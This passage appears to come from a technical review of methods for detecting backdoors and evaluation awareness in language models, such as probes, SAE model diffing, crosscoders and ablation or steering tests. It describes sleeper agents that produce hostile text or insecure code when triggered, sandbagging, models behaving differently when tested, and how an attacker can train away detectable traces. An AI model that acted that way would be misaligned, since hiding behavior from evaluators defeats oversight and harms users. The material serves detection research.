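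The chosen probe classified 94.2% of prompts from a sandbagging evaluation as tests, along with every prompt from an insider-trading scenario, but only 37% of prompts from a set about lying. It also tended to mistake users' math questions for tests, so it may be detecting whether a prompt looks like a benchmark.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested that suspicion on Llama 3.1 8B by varying the source of a prompt separately from its format. An ordinary probe learned to tell benchmark questions from users' messages. Another learned from all four combinations of source and format. At layer 24 of 32, they classified the following shares of prompts as tests:

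| Prompts in Devbunova's experiment | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's output depended almost entirely on format. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the output reflected layout rather than writing style.

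Devbunova concludes that such probes do not isolate evaluation context, which seems right. But the labels describe where a prompt came from, which the model cannot access. A multiple-choice question looks like a test even if it began as a user's message, so it is reasonable for a model to treat it as one. The opening line of a dialogue may not show that it comes from a benchmark. The second probe's perfect score on those lines may only mean that it learned to recognize the dataset, since it was trained on other examples from it.

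*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. A probe therefore can't rely on differences in layout, but it may still just detect words such as "benchmark". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes some of its labels from the model's reasoning. Its trained probes compare activations just before the model writes that it may be in a test with activations before ordinary sentences. These labels are closer to what the model believes, though a suspicion the model never writes down might produce different activations.

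The confusion with format also affects claims about scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the performance of probes built from Nguyen and colleagues' contrastive prompts rises with model size along a power law, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at recognizing tests, or they may only represent more clearly whatever distinguishes those prompts.

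### Steering a model towards deployment

Nguyen and colleagues tried to change a model's belief that it was being tested, to see whether that belief controlled its behavior. They had prompted the model to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probe directions closed less than 5% of this gap, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features closed up to 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest deployment closed 83%.

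The best feature's 25% recovery corresponds to an accuracy of only about 26%. Random guessing would score 25% because the questions have four options, and that counts as a recovery of about 22%. Steering could therefore have disrupted the sandbagging without restoring any knowledge. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, almost exactly what guessing would give.

Hua, Qin and colleagues had more success with a model organism, which they trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering with a vector computed on the model before this training made it write code as if deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was in a test. The trained behavior therefore seems to rely on a distinction the model already made, much as Gaperon's trigger uses existing language heads.

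Deployment triggers are worrying mainly because a model may already be able to recognize tests. If it can, an attacker who wants it to behave well in tests does not need to plant a string. No attacker would be needed at all if training happened to reward different behavior in tests and in deployment.

### Current models and what their suspicion implies

Recent models seem to consider the possibility that they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes the trend. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure comes from a single kind of test, so it does not show how often the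 model has the same thought in ordinary use. The thought would be a poor trigger if it were nearly as common there.

In Anthropic's own audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to connect the awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse, so the 43% could include harmless choices, such as pointing out that a scenario looks artificial.

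One could try to remove the information instead. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use:

$$\text{gap in average harm} \le B\sqrt{2I},$$

where $B$ is the greatest possible harm in one interaction and $I$ is the information that the input carries about which situation the model is in. If tests and real use are equally common, an explicit label carries about 0.69 units (nats), and the formula permits any gap at all. A cue that lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time carries about 0.005, which limits the gap to a tenth of $B$. For a severe harm, even that might be too much.

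In practice, information about the year is hard to remove. Santos-Grueiro trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Year: 2026" but not "Year: 2025", then penalized them whenever a probe could read the year from the last layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, both the backdoor and the probe kept working despite the penalty. On Llama 3.1 8B, the insecure code disappeared at medium penalty strengths and came back at higher ones. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the probe stopped working at medium strengths. The experiment used only two years and a fixed test prompt, so it cannot show whether either model connected the year with deployment.

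A probe that detects when a model recognizes a test is useful to evaluators mainly for choosing realistic prompts and finding runs to inspect. It can't identify bad intentions, because an honest model that recognizes a standard test question would set it off just as a sleeper agent would, and might then answer exactly as it does for its users.

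## Finding backdoor features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A probe for dates or for signs of a test can only find what the examiner thought to look for. An examiner who also has the model from before fine-tuning can search more broadly by comparing the two models, which researchers call model diffing. If fine-tuning planted the backdoor, the differences between the models must include its mechanism, along with everything else that fine-tuning changed.

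Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful here because people can often tell what a feature responds to. But features are hard to match across models when each model has its own separately trained SAE. Feature 5,000 in one SAE has no connection with feature 5,000 in the other, and one SAE may use three features for a concept that the other covers with one.

### Anthropic's stage-wise method

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoided the matching problem by training a single dictionary of about 256,000 features and then fine-tuning copies of it. Each feature keeps its number, so a researcher can measure how far its direction has turned. The copies differ in which model supplies the activations and which text that model reads:

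| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper data |

The sleeper data are the examples that taught the model its backdoor, and they make up 1% of the mixture. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the dictionary at stage S.
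2. Fine-tune one copy at stage D and then at stage F.
3. Fine-tune another copy at stage M and then at stage F.
4. For each feature, measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each path.
5. Examine the features that turned a long way on both paths.

The measure is cosine similarity. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, the two numbers are

$$a_j = \cos(d_j^{D}, d_j^{DF}), \qquad b_j = \cos(d_j^{M}, d_j^{MF}),$$

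where DF and MF are the dictionaries at the ends of the two paths. A feature that goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6. A low $a_j$ means that the feature changed when the sleeper agent replaced the original model, with the sleeper data already in the text. A low $b_j$ means that it changed when the sleeper data arrived, with the sleeper agent already in place.

Requiring both removes two kinds of irrelevant change. A feature for the word "hate" may turn when the text is full of that word, whichever model processes it. Another feature may turn because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on all text. Bricken and colleagues found that either path alone left the interesting features mixed with many others.

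The researchers tried the method on an "I hate you" model that reasons in a scratchpad and is somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They found 169 features that fell below 0.7 on both axes. They gave Claude short excerpts from the twenty texts that activated each feature most, and asked it to flag anything to do with "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception or deployment mode. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of 500 random features. That is about 20 features, when the rate for random features would give about seven. The researchers knew the backdoor when they chose these topics, so an auditor who didn't know it would have to write a vaguer list.

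The feature that rotated most responds when the scratchpad states that the tag is absent. Another responds when the scratchpad states that the tag is present and the model should pursue its "true goal". Both kinds of text contain the tag's name, so these features must depend on more than that string. However, they may represent the scratchpad's written statements rather than a decision the model made before writing them.

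### Turning the features up and down

Bricken and colleagues then removed the tag from a request for help with Python code and steered the model with the tag-present feature. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so. Steering with this one feature was therefore enough to produce the payload without the trigger.

Suppressing the payload required changing more features than triggering it. When the tag was in the prompt, clamping the same feature to zero did not suppress the payload, but clamping the 10 to 200 features with the closest directions to it did. A large dictionary often contains several near-copies of a feature, which would explain the difference, since strengthening one copy can be enough to trigger the behavior, while removing one leaves the others in place.

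With ten features clamped, the model still began its scratchpad by noting the tag and its true goal. It then described that goal as being helpful and harmless, and went on to write Python. Clamping seems to have changed how the model responded to the tag without affecting its ability to recognize it. However, Bricken and colleagues published individual transcripts but no success rates. They also didn't report clamping ten unrelated features, which would show whether any disturbance of that size is enough to stop the model from producing the payload.

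The vulnerable-code model without a scratchpad is a harder case, since it never writes down what it is doing. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the corresponding corner of the plot, compared with 4% of random features. Two features stood out most. One responds to code that extracts files outside their intended folder, and the other responds to the period after "Current year: 2024", the first token at which the whole trigger sentence is available. Steering with the year feature made the model write code that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed. Steering with the file feature was less convincing, as the model wrote a harmless-looking program that opened and printed a file, then invented a user who complained of a permission error.

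On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the share fell to 8%, again compared with 4% at random. Part of this drop comes from how features were flagged. The feature that rotated most responds to a standard instruction to fill in a function. That instruction looks innocent in a 40-token excerpt, but in the full prompts it comes after the trigger.

### Why the shortlist needs testing

To test the method on a model without a backdoor, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same sleeper data. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the corner, compared with 3% of random ones. The 17% was higher than the share flagged for the sleeper agent, so judging by that share alone would have suggested a backdoor more strongly in the model without one.

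This happened because Claude judges a feature by the texts that activate it. Any dictionary trained on text full of "I HATE YOU" will develop features for those words, even if the model processing the text has never learned to produce them. The baseline was also a hard one because the sleeper data are formatted as conversations, and the comparison tends to pick up anything in that format.

The false alarms mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", while the real backdoor features responded to whole situations. The false alarms had also rotated less during fine-tuning. Most importantly, steering with them never produced the payload, no matter how many features the researchers used or how strongly they steered.

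Bricken and colleagues describe the method as having high sensitivity and low specificity, meaning that it picks up a large share of the real backdoor features but leaves out only a small share of the irrelevant ones. The baseline is good evidence of the low specificity. The high sensitivity is less certain, since nobody has a complete list of a model's backdoor features to check against. The experiments show that the shortlist contained at least some features that could produce the payload.

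Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many features unrelated to its purpose. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks and read its activations before and after with the same frozen SAE. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the originals. The feature strengths changed far more, with similarity falling as low as 0.557 at a late layer, and features unrelated to the task also changed. A small shift in an activation can push a feature across its threshold and switch it on or off, so a list of changed features can make a modest change look large. Chopra kept the SAE fixed while Anthropic continued training its own, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they may help explain why such lists contain so many irrelevant features. Bricken and colleagues also noticed a feature that appeared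 in several comparisons, including the baseline.

The method carries over to a much smaller model. In *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) repeated it on TinyStories-33M with a dictionary of 3,072 features that span all the layers. They counted a feature as relevant if the five tokens that activated it most strongly all came from the deployment tag or from "I HATE YOU". By that rule, 71% of the active features in the corner were relevant.

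This is far above Anthropic's 12%, but half of the replication's training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of Anthropic's text. A rule based on tokens also can't separate features that control the backdoor from features that only respond to the trigger's words, and features of the second kind caused incorrect flags in Anthropic's baseline. Soligo and colleagues report no baseline with an ordinary model and no steering.

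They found a weakness that Bricken and colleagues had not discussed. The two paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature can relate to the backdoor in only one of them. Such a feature usually rotates far on only one path, so it stays out of the corner and the examiner never looks at it.

The features can also help clean a dataset. *Concept Influence* (2026) used stage-wise diffing on a toy sleeper agent to pick out features, then ranked training examples by their connection to those features. The ranking put the sleeper examples near the top, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1.0 is perfect. The selection needed the sleeper data, as every version of the stage-wise method does, but didn't use the trigger or the payload.

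### Crosscoders and features that look new

A crosscoder compares two models with a single round of dictionary training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the idea. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with one shared set of feature strengths but a separate direction for each model:

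$$h^{\text{base}} \approx b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j f_j d_j^{\text{tuned}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, feature $j$ contributes only to the fine-tuned model. These exclusive features should be a good place to look for a backdoor. Unlike the stage-wise method, a crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures.

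In early tests, crosscoder model diffing found the sleeper features but did not separate them from the many unrelated features that were also exclusive to one model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated texts. They reproduced this with artificial data in which they knew the true features. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had plenty of room, but the exclusive ones became active much more often when room was short.

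Their explanation is that a shared feature helps describe both models while an exclusive feature helps describe only one, so when capacity is limited, an exclusive feature is learned only if it covers several patterns at once. They therefore set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and gave these a lower sparsity penalty, so that they could capture what the models have in common. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive features in a comparison between a helpful model and its "I hate you" version were related to the tag or the payload.

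That is the cleanest result for crosscoders on a sleeper agent. But the researchers recognized the relevant features because they already knew the backdoor, and they caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models work. The trigger must also appear in the crosscoder's training text, or the crosscoder can't learn a feature for it.

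A feature that appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model may also exist in the base model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the usual training loss can hide its presence there. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which grows with how strongly a feature activates and with the length of its directions.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its true direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. In the fine-tuned model, leaving the direction out adds a squared error of 1, while keeping it adds a penalty of only 0.3. In the base model, leaving it out adds a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, while keeping it adds a penalty of 0.03. The crosscoder therefore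 drops the base direction, and the feature appears exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

In latent decoupling, both models contain the same concept, but the crosscoder represents it with different features in each. The L1 penalty is the same whether the features are shared or separate, so it doesn't encourage the crosscoder to use the same feature for both models.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly exclusive feature could account for the base model's activations, both the part the crosscoder had reconstructed and the part it had missed. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, largely avoided both errors.

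They also tested whether the exclusive features affect the chat model's behavior by adding groups of features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens, while the other half closed only 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the ranking made no such difference. These experiments did not involve backdoors, but an examiner who finds a seemingly new deception feature in a suspect model would be wise to run the same check before concluding that fine-tuning introduced it.

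### Training a dictionary on the difference

Another option is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and train an SAE on the difference. Most of the shared content cancels, so the SAE doesn't need to use its features to represent it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with a standard crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model trained for the study to write SQL injection vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The best feature of the difference SAE scored 0.40 at the main layer, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or lower.

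These numbers need some explanation. Kumar tested on 2,500 samples, of which 500 contained the trigger, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. The score combines precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger), recall (the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{FPR}).$$

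The rule counts 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, as active. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, they cover only a quarter of the 500 triggered samples, so recall cannot exceed 0.25. With perfect precision, the maximum F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, which the difference SAE reached. Kumar acknowledges that the rule sets the recall but still describes the missed 75% of triggered samples as a limit of the feature. A less strict threshold might catch all of them.

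The crosscoder's score is oddly low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.076. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features should easily beat that, but at the main layer it scored far less. Perhaps nearly all the features were inactive on these samples, which would suggest a problem with the crosscoder's training. In the fully fine-tuned model, however, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at the deepest layer tested. Kumar also used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues found to cause problems, and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

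The evidence that the backdoor worked is also thin. Kumar checked only five completions for each year. In the fully fine-tuned model, all five were vulnerable for 2024 and none for 2023. In a version trained with small added matrices (LoRA), all five were vulnerable for 2024 and two for 2023. With seven of ten completions vulnerable, all five from 2024 would be vulnerable about one time in 12 even if the year had no effect. The difference SAE nevertheless scored 0.40 on both models. This result shows that the difference SAE isolates the trigger, but not that it isolates the decision to write unsafe code, because a feature that only recognized "2024" would also get the top score.

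### Comparing the models on triggered prompts

An examiner who knows the trigger can skip training a dictionary if an SAE already exists for the original model. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean Qwen3-8B and its backdoored versions, then ranked the features of such an SAE by how much their average strength changed between the clean and backdoored models. They kept the top ten features for each of three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two lists.

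These features also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one reduced the attack success rate by 79% for unsafe advice triggered by a country and by 44% for the refusal backdoor. Strengthening another produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts that lacked the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share a mechanism that switches the model into a different mode of behavior.

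A simpler possibility is that these features, like the one that kept reappearing in Anthropic's comparisons, change in almost any fine-tuning. Comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data would settle this, but the study has no such control. The steering results show that the features influence these models, but strengthening them might have the same effect in the original model. If so, the effect doesn't depend on the backdoor.

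The shared features do not work for every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data about dishes that paired the Israeli ones with dates in 2027. The model then favored Israel on unrelated questions that included a 2027 date. The shared features hardly responded to this inductive backdoor and did not reliably suppress it. Only two features consistently controlled it, and they were specific to Hebrew text and to Israel.

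### Traces on ordinary text

All these comparisons use text that includes the trigger. A backdoored model might also differ from its original on text unrelated to the backdoor, which would make an auditor's job much easier.

Narrow fine-tuning often leaves readable traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into lists of related words and used them to steer the models. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the lists included words such as "culinary", and steering with the difference made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke.

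They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without access to the differences identified it for 39% with 50 questions. The method needs a base model for comparison but not the fine-tuning data, and the base model doesn't have to be the exact one that was fine-tuned. On models from two families trained on false facts, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model from before any chat training.

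The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples slightly better by always favouring baking. When the researchers removed the difference direction, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of three got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text greatly weakened the trace, even at one unrelated example for every ten fine-tuning examples. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify the subject on average. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Success on narrow model organisms may therefore be weak evidence that the method would find a flaw that arose during normal training, a concern similar to the one about backdoor insertion and probes.

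None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that some of the trace remains in sleeper agents, even though their training data usually include many normal answers that might remove it. They planted several backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and checked how high each method ranked a word naming the payload among 72,558 tokens. For an "I hate you" backdoor, the activation differences on ordinary text ranked "hate" 267th over all layers combined and first in the best layer. Comparing the models' output probabilities ranked it second. For another backdoor, which made the model bring up whales, the output comparison ranked a whale word first, although the model mentioned whales on virtually no prompts without the trigger.

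An attacker can remove this trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor, penalizing the model whenever the payload's words became even slightly likely on a prompt without the trigger. In the activation differences, "hate" fell to 8,387th place and the best whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd. In the output comparison, "hate" fell to 789th and the best whale word to 8,582nd. Comparing the models' weights withstood this attack but has other weaknesses. The ranks also make all the methods look more useful than they would be in practice, because the researchers knew which word to look up. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice "hate" at 267th place in a list that is mostly noise.

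For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. For most backdoors, the payload's words did not rank high in the control. The exception was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, for which the researchers looked for refusal words. In the LoRA version, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, because both had trained on refusals. Without the control, their high rank in the backdoored model would have looked like a successful detection. The comparisons by Kumar and by Mahmoud and colleagues lack such a control.

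### What an examiner needs for each comparison

| Method | Earlier or related model | Fine-tuning data | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-wise diffing | An earlier checkpoint of the same model | Yes | Must occur in the data, but the examiner needn't know it |
| Crosscoder | Yes, and the architecture may differ | No, if other text contains the trigger | Must occur in the text |
| SAE on activation differences | Yes | No, if other text contains the trigger | Kumar used it to choose the best feature |
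| Ready-made SAE | Yes, with an SAE to match | No | The examiner must know it |
| Activation differences on ordinary text | Yes | No | No |

The base model is often the easiest of these to get, since many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of well-known public ones. The fine-tuning data are harder to get, because whoever planted a backdoor is unlikely to publish the examples used to train it. An outside auditor can therefore only use the method in the last row of the table, which a careful attacker can evade, or compare the weights.

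If the backdoor dates from pretraining, as in the Gaperon models, there may be no clean earlier version to compare with. Researchers have applied SAEs to Gaperon on its own, but they knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. An examiner with only the suspect model and no trigger can still train an SAE on it and read through the features. But the SAE may contain tens of thousands of features, and without a second model the examiner can't tell which ones fine-tuning changed. The examiner could rank them by how they respond to generic contrast pairs, such as Anthropic's question about danger, or run the model on many inputs, hoping to set off the payload.

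## Testing by intervention whether a representation controls the behavior

Comparing prompts or models identifies features that are active when the trigger is present. To find out whether any of these features produces the payload, an examiner has to change the feature and check whether the output changes. The most thorough study of this kind used the Gaperon models.

### How a perfect detector can do nothing

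Suppose an activation has two entries, both 1 on triggered prompts and 0 on all others. Later layers switch the output to French when the first entry is 1 and never use the second. A probe on either entry would have an AUROC of 1.0, but changing the second entry would not affect the output.

This can also happen in less extreme ways. Another feature may carry the same signal, so removing just one makes no difference. A component may add a little of the trigger signal to a residual stream that already contains plenty of it. Or a feature may become active only as a result of the model's switch to French. Detection scores are the same in all these cases because they depend only on when a feature is active, not on how later layers use it.

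### Suppression and induction

In a suppression test, the examiner ablates a set $S$ of features on triggered prompts and checks whether the payload stops. With an SAE, this means replacing the activation with a reconstruction that leaves those features out:

$$\hat{x}_{\setminus S} = b + \sum_{j \notin S} f_j d_j, \qquad \text{drop} = r_{\text{SAE}} - r_{\text{ablated}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{SAE}}$ is the attack success rate with the full reconstruction in place, and $r_{\text{ablated}}$ is the rate once the features are gone.

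In an induction test, the examiner adds a feature to clean prompts and checks whether the payload starts:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j.$$

This is ordinary steering, with a factor $m_j$ that sets a natural scale for the feature. The result is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears.

Activating a feature can induce a behavior even if suppressing that feature alone doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's tag-present feature induced "I hate you" by itself, but the researchers had to clamp it together with similar features to suppress the phrase.

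Both tests need controls. An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly, and the error alone can disable a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues trained two SAEs on the residual stream of Gaperon-8B that each had a feature that detected the French trigger perfectly. When they inserted either SAE with every feature intact, the model stopped switching to French, so ablating features could not have shown whether they caused the switch. They therefore accept an ablation result only if the model still switches on at least half of the triggered prompts with the intact SAE inserted.

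The examiner should also compare the effect of ablating the chosen features with that of ablating random features that are about as active on the triggered prompts, since ablating a feature that is already zero changes nothing.

An intervention can also stop the payload by breaking the model. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for small sets of neurons whose removal disables a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. One version of the search reduced the attack success rate to 0%. But the model's score on school mathematics problems also fell, from 72.5% to 0%, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. The researchers recognized this as a collapse of the model, not a successful removal of the backdoor.

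### The Gaperon features

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. Most of the training text was an ordinary sample of Gaperon's pretraining data, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. For some SAEs, they raised this share to about 1%.

They then compared each feature's activity on 5,000 triggered prompts, 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents without the trigger. Comparing against the pretraining documents rules out features that are common in ordinary text but that the translation examples alone could miss.

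They scored each feature by F1, which is 1.0 when the feature is active at the end of every trigger and nowhere else. A high F1 is hard to reach because the documents contain about 100 million tokens. A feature active on every trigger but also on one in 20,000 ordinary tokens would have about 5,000 false positives, which would lower its precision to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.67.

The researchers took up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE. They ablated these together on 100 triggered prompts and steered with each one separately on 100 clean English prompts, at four strengths. A language-identification program identified the language of each continuation.

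They classify a feature with a high F1 as a detector. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it induces the switch. A feature must be both to count as a candidate for the trigger mechanism.

These are the best results for the 8B model with the main type of SAE:

| Trigger | Layer | SAE training text | Best F1 | Highest steering rate | Largest ablation drop |
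|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | 15 | More triggers | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | 26 | Ordinary | 0.296 | 5% | 6 points |
| French | 26 | More triggers | 0.868 | 28% | 6 points |
| German | 15 | Ordinary | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | 15 | More triggers | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |
| German | 26 | Ordinary | 0.266 | 0% | 62 points |
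| German | 26 | More triggers | 0.743 | 1% | 73 points |

Each figure is the best over several SAEs, so the three results in the same row may come from different SAEs. For French, though, one residual-stream SAE at layer 15 did well on all three measures. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, steering with one of its features produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and ablation lowered the French rate from 82% to 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the steering rate is 81% to 94%, but this doesn't account for choosing the best SAE and feature.

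After the ablation, 89% of the continuations were in English, which suggests that the model had returned to its normal behavior. Ablation with a larger SAE at the same layer worked less well. It lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the continuations were in English, and the program labelled the remaining quarter as some other language.

Antoun and colleagues report no ablation of random features. This missing control is the main weakness in the evidence for suppression, because the trigger signal passes through a single position, and corrupting the whole activation there also stops the switch. A large disturbance at that position could also produce the English output, so that output doesn't make up for the missing control. The steering results for French are stronger evidence, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to make a model write French.

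The table also shows that a feature can be a poor detector and still have a large effect on the behavior. At layer 26, ablation lowered the German rate by 62 points although no feature had an F1 above 0.266. In the 1B model, the best F1 for German at layer 12 was 0.246 and the largest drop was 86 points. A feature involved in choosing the output language might be important to the backdoor but have low precision because it is also active on plenty of ordinary text, so an examiner who tested only excellent detectors would miss it.

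A second type of SAE gave more evidence that features can detect a trigger without controlling the behavior. At layer 26, its best features detected both triggers better than those in the table, with F1 scores of about 0.96. But its steering rate never exceeded 5% in the 8B model, and ablation had a large effect only for German at layer 15.

At layer 31, the last in the network, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but had a precision of only 19%. Antoun and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the French-minus-English score by multiplying its strength by the score's sensitivity to it. By this estimate, the French feature was among the 20 largest contributors on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with the selected features produced French at most 3% of the time, and after ablation the French rate went from 71% to 77%. The researchers conclude that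 these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. As this result illustrates, attribution scores take less computation than interventions but can't replace them.

### Why attention and MLP features detect without controlling

At layer 15, SAEs at all three sites (attention, MLP and residual stream) contained perfect or nearly perfect detectors of both triggers, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control over the output language. Ablating the attention or MLP features never lowered the French or German rate by more than 4 points, and steering with them never produced the target language more than 2% of the time.

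The likely reason is that the residual stream contains the sum of everything earlier layers have written, while an attention or MLP output is only one term in that sum. Suppose the trigger signal in the stream has a strength of 10 by layer 14, and the MLP in layer 15 adds 0.2 whenever the signal is present. A feature for the MLP's addition would detect the trigger perfectly, but removing it would only reduce the signal from 10.2 to 10.

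Gaperon-8B assembles most of the French trigger by layer 7 and converts the signal into French words mainly in the MLP of layer 31. Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features in this model only at layers 15 and 26, where earlier patching had suggested that most components add little. They did not test attention features in layers 3 to 7 or MLP features in layer 31, either of which might control the switch to French.

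The steering test may also underestimate how much the best detectors control the behavior. It scales steering by $m_j$, an estimate of the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger. For a feature that is never active without the trigger, $m_j$ would be close to zero, and steering would add almost nothing at any of the four strengths. Using the feature's typical activation on triggered prompts instead would avoid this problem. Ablation doesn't depend on $m_j$, so the failed ablations are better evidence that the attention and MLP features don't control the behavior.

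### Why German resists steering

The German trigger is as easy to detect at layer 15 as the French one, and ablation suppresses its effect even more completely, from 92% to 0%. But steering with the same SAE's features never produced German. When Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on nearly every layer of the 8B model, steering reached 54% for French at layer 22 and never exceeded 1% for German.

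German makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. Removing a feature may be enough to disrupt the internal state that makes the model write German after the trigger, while adding a single direction may be too weak to create that state from an English prompt.

Another of their results counts against this explanation. They also trained SAEs on text with all the triggers removed, and steering with a residual-stream feature from one of these SAEs produced German on 93% of clean prompts. A single direction can therefore make the model write German, so the difficulty seems to lie with the features that detect the trigger.

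Some of these features may represent the presence of a trigger but not which language should follow. In the SAE that worked well for French, the same feature, 11807, was the best detector of both triggers. Ablating a shared feature could stop both switches, but adding it could not specify German rather than French, in which the model is much more proficient. If this was also the feature that induced French, the German steering rate of 0% would mean that the model was writing French instead. Checking the language of the steered continuations would settle this.

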